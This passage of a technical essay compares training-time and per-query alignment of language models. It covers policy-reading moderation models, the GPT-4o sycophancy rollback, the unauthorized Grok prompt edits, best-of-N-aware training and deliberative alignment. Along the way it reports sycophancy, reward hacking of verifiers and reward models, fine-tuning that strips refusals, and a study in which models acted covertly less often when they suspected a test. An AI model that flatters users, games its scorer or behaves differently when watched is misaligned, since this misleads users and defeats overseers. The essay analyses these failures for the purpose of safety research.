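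Even so, many values are hard to turn into a scorer without examples. A rule such as "don't help people cheat in this game" is easy to write down, but a program can't check it by matching words. A model that can read and apply the rule would make revision much easier.

### Rules that a model reads when it needs them

Companies already use such models for content moderation, deciding whether a message or a model's reply breaks a set of rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two of them, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing its text.

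Amortization can apply to judging as well as writing. An ordinary classifier, for example, learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy. Its training data doesn't include the policy, so it has to infer the rules from the labels, and changing the policy means relabelling the examples and retraining the classifier.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the accuracy of the new models on three tests. In the first, a model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them. The other two use F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. Safety Reasoner is a similar model that OpenAI uses internally.

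| Model | Correct under every policy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. The results still show that applying several written policies together is difficult, even for models built to do it.

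The last two rows are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard. Training raised the larger one from 32.5% to 46.3%. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding Safety Reasoner for agreeing with human experts on how policies apply. The weights therefore hold the skill of applying a policy but not the policy itself, so the developer can train the model once and keep using it after the rules change.

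OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI tells developers that a classifier trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better on its particular task. The published tests include no such classifier, so the size of this advantage is unknown. OpenAI recommends having the model read the policy at run time mainly when a risk is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier.

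A written policy can also be too long. Early tests suggested that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, at over 35,000 tokens, would be far too long for this model to read on every query, but training can use a document of any length.

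The method also takes a lot of computation. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computation for safety reasoning. To reduce this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. If a small classifier takes a hundredth as much computation as the reasoning model and passes on 2% of messages, the average computation per message is 3% of what it would be if the reasoning model ran on everything.

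The small classifier limits the accuracy of the whole system, because the reasoning model never receives the messages the classifier misses. If the classifier finds 98% of the harmful messages and the reasoning model recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A new policy on a subject the classifier wasn't trained to detect would also have little effect until someone retrained the classifier. But subjects probably change less often than the rules about them, so it makes sense to amortize the subject filter.

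OpenAI sometimes shows the user a reply before Safety Reasoner has finished checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This removes the wait but lets a harmful reply appear briefly. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks. It says it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct the values of a model already in wide use. An update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training added, among other changes, a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

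OpenAI still opposed sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, has a section against it. Training had moved the weights away from values that were still in the Spec.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the new weights |
| 27 April, late at night | Edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
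| 28 April | Began returning to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours |

The system prompt was the quickest thing to change. OpenAI says it edited the prompt to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but it still replaced the weights the next day. The replacement took a full day so that the service would stay stable. If each of the 500 million weekly users sent one query a week, about 70 million queries would arrive in that time.

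OpenAI could go back because it still had weights that behaved acceptably. It also had to give up the intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data. If it had wanted behaviour that no earlier version showed, it would have had to train a new model or rely on the prompt in the meantime.

Noticing the problem took longer than either remedy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it decided to release the model. Per-query alignment would not have prevented this mistake, since a sampler that scored drafts partly by predicted thumbs-up ratings would probably have picked flattering ones too. But the sampler's developer could have set that score's weight to zero on the Sunday night and kept the other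 improvements.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

One person can spoil a system prompt as quickly as a company can fix it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process for prompt changes. The modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

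The change affected unrelated questions, as a correction does, because the model reads the same prompt with every query. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's replies around the clock. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

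It would be harder for one person to do this through training, which takes longer, involves more people and normally ends with tests. But a bad change can pass those tests, as the GPT-4o update did. A bad change is also harder to find in the weights, where nobody can read a value directly, than in a prompt, which anyone can read. And training gives little protection if an attacker has a copy of the weights. Six steps of fine-tuning undid most of Llama 2's refusals.

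Reviewing edits reduces the risk to prompts without slowing changes much. A second person can approve an edit in minutes, so a company could require approval and still correct a model the same night. The reward model, the weights on its different scores and the policy that a moderation model reads need the same protection, since a change to any of them also takes effect from the next query.

Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks after an update that, according to KEYT, stayed active for 16 hours. xAI blamed several instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. He suggested that the company update its public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

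## Combining a trained policy with per-query refinement

Developers can combine training with per-query computation by using a trained model to produce a good first guess, then improving that guess with a limited amount of work on each query. Researchers have studied this kind of semi-amortized method most closely in autoencoders.

### Semi-amortized autoencoders

An ordinary variational autoencoder uses the encoder's output as it stands. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, treat it as a starting point. Let v stand for the means and variances that describe the approximate posterior q. For each training example, the algorithm has three steps:

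1. The encoder proposes a starting value, v_0.
2. The program takes K steps of gradient ascent on the ELBO for this example alone, v_(k+1) = v_k + α·∇L(v_k), where α is the step size.
3. The program updates the weights of the encoder and the decoder to raise L(v_K), the ELBO after refinement.

Earlier hybrids trained the encoder to make a good guess on its own, or to imitate the refined values. Kim and colleagues instead pass the derivative back through all K refinement steps, so the encoder learns to make guesses that give good results after refinement. Suppose the ELBO falls below its maximum by ½·h·(v − v*)², where v* is the best value of v and h is the curvature. Each step of size α then multiplies the error v − v* by 1 − αh. With α = 0.5, ten steps reduce the shortfall in the ELBO to about a millionth of its starting value where h = 1, but only to 36% where h = 0.1. Refinement soon corrects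 errors in sharply curved directions, so the encoder should use its capacity on the flat ones. In practice, unless Kim and colleagues capped the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too much on refinement and the encoder's guesses became poor.

They tested the method on questions and answers from Yahoo and on the handwritten characters of OMNIGLOT. The table gives upper bounds on −log p(x) in nats, so lower is better.

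| Method | Refinement steps | Yahoo text | OMNIGLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0 | 330.2 | 90.43 |
| Random start, then refinement | 20 | 330.8 | 90.51 |
| Random start, then refinement | 40 | 329.8 | 90.44 |
| Encoder trained on its own guess, then refinement | 20 | 330.5 | 90.19 |
| Encoder trained to imitate the refined values, then refinement | 20 | 330.1 | 90.21 |
| Semi-amortized, trained through the steps | 20 | 327.5 | 90.05 |

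The semi-amortized model did best on both datasets. On OMNIGLOT, even 80 steps from a random start (90.27) scored worse than 10 steps from a trained guess (90.20). Most of the gain on text came from learning a better decoder, since an ordinary autoencoder improved only slightly when 40 refinement steps replaced its encoder at test time.

That benefit doesn't carry over to alignment, where the target is fixed. Kim and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is closer to that situation. They generated artificial sequences from a known decoder and kept it fixed, so only inference could improve. The true value of −log p(x) was about 19.63. The encoder alone reached 21.77, 20 steps from a random start reached 22.33, and the semi-amortized method reached 20.13, which closes about three quarters of the gap between the encoder and the true value.

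Most of the extra computation happens during training. Each refinement step requires a gradient through the decoder, and backpropagating through that step requires at least one more, so 20 steps add at least 40 gradient computations to every update. Refinement also slows down each use of the model after training. Kim and Pavlovic (2020), in *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders*, add that the results depend heavily on the step size and the number of steps, which are hard to tune.

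Their alternative needs only one pass at test time. They train an encoder, then train a second to fit the data well while differing as much as possible from the first, and mix the two outputs. They can repeat this several times. On several standard datasets, the mixture fitted held-out data better than the semi-amortized methods they compared it with.

The adaptive encoder of Pollastro and colleagues also works in one pass, using a second network to adjust the encoder's weights for each input. On OMNIGLOT it reached 89.73, compared with 90.05 for the semi-amortized method. The comparison is only approximate, because they followed the earlier experimental setup but changed the learning rate and some other settings. Still, it suggests that a better way of sharing weights can sometimes replace refinement.

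### A trained policy as the proposal

In alignment, the fine-tuned policy πθ takes the place of the encoder. A reply is made of discrete tokens, so a program can't nudge it along a gradient as it can a mean or a variance. It can, however, draw N replies from πθ, give each the weight

w(y) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ) / πθ(y|x)

and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. The numerator is the target distribution before division by Z(x). The denominator corrects for the fact that the policy already favours some replies. Guided speculative inference makes the same kind of correction when a small model writes the drafts.

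If the policy matches the target exactly, every reply has the same weight and one draw is enough. If the policy is the reference model, the weights reduce to exp(r/λ) and the method is soft best-of-N. Between these extremes, the number of draws needed depends on C = Σ_y π*(y|x)²/πθ(y|x), the coverage measure from soft best-of-N with the policy in place of the reference model. The same bound applies, so KL(π*‖π_N) is at most log(1 + (C−1)/N).

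In the mushroom example at λ = 0.5, the target gives "Yes, it looks fine" a probability of 0.07, "I can't tell" 0.27, and the advice to have an expert check 0.66. The table shows how many draws guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats.

| Proposal | "Yes, it looks fine" | "I can't tell" | Ask an expert | C | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Policy trained to the λ = 1 target | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 5 |
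| Policy that has nearly dropped the expert | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 435 | about 4,100 |
| Policy that has dropped the expert | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | infinite | no number is enough |
| Half the draws from that policy, half from the reference model | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8.8 | 75 |

The policy trained at λ = 1 is some way from the target, but it still cuts the number of draws from 35 to 5. A policy that never recommends an expert is worse than no training. However many replies the program draws from it, the output settles at 79% "I can't tell" and 21% "Yes, it looks fine", which is the dangerous reply and is three times as common as it should be.

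The effective sample size, the usual warning sign, would not reveal this. It drops when a few replies carry most of the weight, but here it would be about 88% of its maximum because the two remaining replies have fairly similar weights. Taking half the draws from the reference model guards against this with little downside. The mixture gives every reply at least half its reference probability, so C can be at most twice what it would be with the reference model alone.

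RLHF minimizes the reverse KL, which makes it prone to dropping good replies. A policy trained on the forward KL may be a better proposal for per-query refinement, even if it gives more bad replies on its own, because reweighting its samples can reduce the share of bad replies but can't restore good ones that the policy never produces.

Long replies are harder because a reply's weight is a product over all its tokens. If each token independently multiplies C by 1.02, a 200-token reply has a C of about 52. Sequential Monte Carlo can help by reweighting partial replies before differences in their weights build up.

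Weighting the trained policy's replies by exp(r/λ) without the correction counts the reward twice. If the policy already matches the target for λ, the output approaches the target for λ/2, which relies more heavily on the reward model than the developer intended. Ordinary best-of-N on a trained policy has a similar effect.

### Policies that leave no room for search

A policy trained to give one good answer isn't necessarily the best one to search with. Suppose that policy A solves half of all problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest, while policy B solves every problem 40% of the time. With one attempt, A solves 45% of problems and B 40%. With eight attempts and a perfect checker, A solves 50% and B 98%.

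Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. On CodeContests, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The drop is small, but it means that the trained model almost never finds some solutions the original model could find.

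The remedy is to reward replies for their contribution to a group. From n replies to a prompt, the method forms every possible group of k and credits each member with the group's highest score. Suppose four replies score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k = 2. Ordinary training would reinforce the reply that scores 0.5 because it is above the average of 0.375. Under the group credit, that reply is exactly average, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. Training reinforces only the best reply, and the two failures lose less probability than under ordinary training. The method raised the expected best score by up to 3.7 percentage points over the alternatives.

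### Compute Aligned Training

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive a simple correction for several kinds of search. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, then N attempts contain it with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. Maximizing the logarithm of this quantity instead of log p multiplies the usual training gradient for each example by

w = N·p·(1−p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1−p)^N]

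At N = 1 the factor is 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning. At N = 64, an answer with probability p = 0.1% gets 97% of its usual weight in training, one at 1% gets 72%, one at 5% gets 13%, and one at 10% gets less than 1%. Training therefore gives little weight to problems that 64 attempts would almost certainly solve and concentrates on the others. The factor takes almost no extra computation, because training computes p anyway.

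They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the MATH benchmark. These are the percentages of problems solved at least once:

| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 37.9 | 59.8 |
| For N = 4 | 15.2 | 39.9 | 63.8 |
| For N = 16 | 14.5 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| For N = 64 | 13.5 | 38.7 | 67.6 |

The standard errors are about two points, so the gain at 64 attempts is fairly reliable, while the loss at one attempt could be chance. But each increase in N during training lowered the single-attempt score. The corresponding reinforcement learning method raised the score at 32 attempts from 35.8% to 40.0%.

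For a majority vote, the factor concentrates training on answers close to winning. The gain was smaller, from 23.9% to at most 26.2% with 64 votes. Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that their factors can make training noisier, and that the ones for majority voting and best-of-N are approximations.

### Training with the scorer that will choose

These gains at 64 attempts assume a perfect verifier. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) also considers a learned verifier that sometimes selects the wrong reply. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates N replies, the verifier selects one, and the reward depends on whether that reply is actually correct. The policy can therefore learn to avoid incorrect replies that the verifier would select.

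Before training, Gemma 2B produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 60.0% of MATH problems, but the verifier picked a correct one on only 26.8%. Training with the verifier in the loop raised that to 30.8%. It also raised single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%, so training a model for search doesn't always make it worse without search. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores did poorly, probably because the policy exploited the verifier's errors.

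The best training method depended on how the program would choose among replies at test time. When Chow and colleagues used true correctness to select replies during training, the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 attempts rose to 67.0%. But when the verifier chose at test time, that policy did substantially worse than the one trained with the verifier. The policy trained with the verifier barely raised the share of problems with a correct answer among its 32 attempts. This weakens one of the main attractions of per-query alignment, the ability to replace the scorer quickly, because the policy will have learned to work with the old one.

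On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks whose answers can be checked with tests, training for search raised the share of tasks solved within 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

### InfAlign

General conversation usually has no correct answer, so *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) aims for a high win rate after search, which is how often the best of N replies from the trained policy beats the best of N from the reference model. The paper proves that the policy with the best trade-off between this win rate and the KL penalty also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a different reward. Developers can therefore keep their usual algorithm and change only the reward.

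To compute the new reward, the program first draws 100 replies to each training prompt from the reference model and replaces a reply's raw score with u, the share of those replies that it outscores. This calibration puts scores for all prompts on the same scale. The program then transforms u with a function chosen to suit the search. For best-of-4, e^(10u) works almost as well as the best function found by numerical optimization.

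The paper also covers an attacker who sends the same harmful request N times and keeps the worst reply. This "worst-of-N" attack calls for a very different reward function, −e^(−10u) at N = 4. The table shows how each reward divides the credit for lifting a reply from the 10th percentile to the top.

| Improvement | u | log u | e^(10u) | −e^(−10u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th to 50th percentile | 44% | 70% | 1% | 98% |
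| 50th to 90th percentile | 44% | 26% | 36% | 2% |
| 90th percentile to the top | 11% | 5% | 63% | almost 0% |

The log u column gives the reward used in best-of-N distillation. This reward suits a policy that will answer without per-query refinement and so needs to avoid bad replies. If best-of-N will discard the bad replies, it is better to train the policy to produce a few excellent ones. Against a persistent attacker, almost all the value comes from improving the policy's worst replies.

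Balashankar and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model and used a larger one as the judge. With best-of-4, the win rate was up to 3% higher than the best existing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. With worst-of-4, it was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. The judge's choices matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A policy trained with e^(10u) also beat the existing methods at N = 2 and N = 32, so developers don't need to know N exactly.

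Developers need to know who will choose among the replies. A chatbot may run best-of-N for ordinary users and also face attackers who ask repeatedly, and no single transformation is best for both. For safety, the worst-of-N reward seems the better default, because a developer can add more draws for helpfulness later but can't control how many times an attacker asks.

### Updating the weights for one query

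Test-time training uses the replies and scores from one query to update the model's weights, so that later attempts at the same query improve. In terms of the amortization gap, the goal is to find θx, the best weights for prompt x alone. AlphaProof, the first system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning at test time.

In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) ask when test-time training should beat sampling from fixed weights. They consider a reply of n tokens and a value model that estimates ψ, the average of exp(r/λ) over all completions of a prefix. With exact values, n steps are enough to draw a reply from the target distribution. If the estimates may be wrong by a constant factor, known methods need about n² calls to the models. One method adds a token at a time and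 deletes the latest token when the estimates suggest it was a poor choice. Sequential Monte Carlo also needs about n² calls but can make many of them in parallel.

Golowich and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can use far fewer than n² calls for a reply of n tokens. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take on the order of a million calls instead of a thousand. This is because an error in the value model at one prefix may give no information about its errors elsewhere.

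Test-time training helps if the errors have structure that the model can learn. Golowich and colleagues represent this structure as a known list of possible targets that includes the true one. If the logarithm of the list's length grows more slowly than n², fewer than n² calls are enough, because each score rules out some targets and improves later guesses.

This condition is demanding for a neural network. For a million adjustable weights stored at 16 bits each, the natural logarithm of the number of possible combinations is about 11 million, while n² is only a million for a 1,000-token reply. Many of those combinations would behave alike, so this crude count doesn't rule out a benefit, but it does mean the theorem doesn't directly explain why test-time training works on large models. The theorem also counts calls to the models, not total computation.

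That computation can be large. Suppose a developer runs 50 updates for one query, each with 16 replies of 500 tokens, on the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Generating the replies, scoring them with a reward model of the same size and training on them takes about 130 times the extra computation of best-of-16. That much computation is easier to justify for an open mathematical problem than for an everyday question.

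The developer can discard the updated weights afterwards, so the training can't change replies to other prompts. Reward hacking is a bigger concern, because weights fitted to one prompt can reproduce every mistake that the reward model makes on it. Test-time training is therefore safest when a program can check the answer, as in formal mathematics, and riskiest when a learned model judges values.

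### Adjusting the strength of trained values

A less expensive combination keeps both the reference model and the trained policy and lets the developer choose how far to go from one to the other. If the policy matches the target for λ, then

π_s(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·[πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x)]^s

is the target for λ/s. Setting s = 0 gives the reference model, s = 1 the trained policy, and s = 2 the policy that training with half the KL penalty would ideally have produced. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, describe an existing method, decoding-time realignment, that approximates this formula one token at a time. Both models compute a score for each possible next token, and the program uses s times the policy's score plus (1 − s) times the reference model's.

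Like other methods that combine models token by token, this one isn't exact. In the mushroom example, with a policy trained at λ = 1 and s = 2, the exact target gives the dangerous reply 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the token-by-token version.

Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory for each reply. Zhu and colleagues therefore train only a copy of the model's bottom layer. Each input goes through both the copy and the original layer, and the program combines the two sets of final scores in the same way. This avoids storing a second full model but still slows generation. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

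| Model | Before DPO | After full DPO | Two models, s = 2 | Added layer, s = 1 | Added layer, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0% | 11.6% | 19.8% | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% | 24.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.8% | 15.6% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 50.3% |

Increasing the strength beyond its trained level helped the three larger models considerably, which suggests that DPO had stopped short of the best setting. It made the smallest model worse when two models ran together. As s rose from 0.5 to 2 with the added layer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for second replies in a conversation fell from 7.53 to 5.58 out of 10, a decline that win rates on single requests did not reflect.

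Once developers have found a good strength, they can train its effect back into a single model. Zhu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model for only 200 steps, using the combined scores as the teacher. At s = 2, this shortened the model's answers by 42% and raised its accuracy on three mathematics tests.

The strength setting s scales all the changes from training together. After the GPT-4o update, for example, a lower s would have reduced the sycophancy, but also the improvements that came with it. A higher s amplifies the reward model's mistakes along with the values. The method can't add a value that neither model has, so it complements a new reward or system prompt but doesn't replace either.

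### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to know what a written safety policy says. The model then reasons about how the policy applies to each request before it replies. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) introduced the method, and OpenAI used it for its o-series reasoning models.

To produce the training data, a reasoning model is given a request and the relevant part of the policy. It writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then a reply. A judge model that also sees the policy selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and replies. This is a form of context distillation, but it trains the model to reason from the policy as well as to give the replies the policy would lead to. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that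 reads the policy to score its replies.

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, the finished model recalls the policy from its weights instead of reading it for every request. The developer therefore has to retrain the model when the policy changes, and the model may recall a rule incorrectly. The user also pays for the reasoning on every query.

Deliberative alignment is only partly semi-amortized in Amos's sense, because the model answers without access to an outside objective. The same weights recall the rules and judge whether the draft follows them. A separate scorer would provide a more independent check but introduce its own errors.

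In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported an attempt to use the method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of principles against such behaviour, then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

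This is a large improvement on unfamiliar tasks, but it probably overstates the change in ordinary use. After training, the models' reasoning more often mentioned that they might be taking a test, and further experiments showed that believing this made them less likely to act covertly. Some serious failures also remained.
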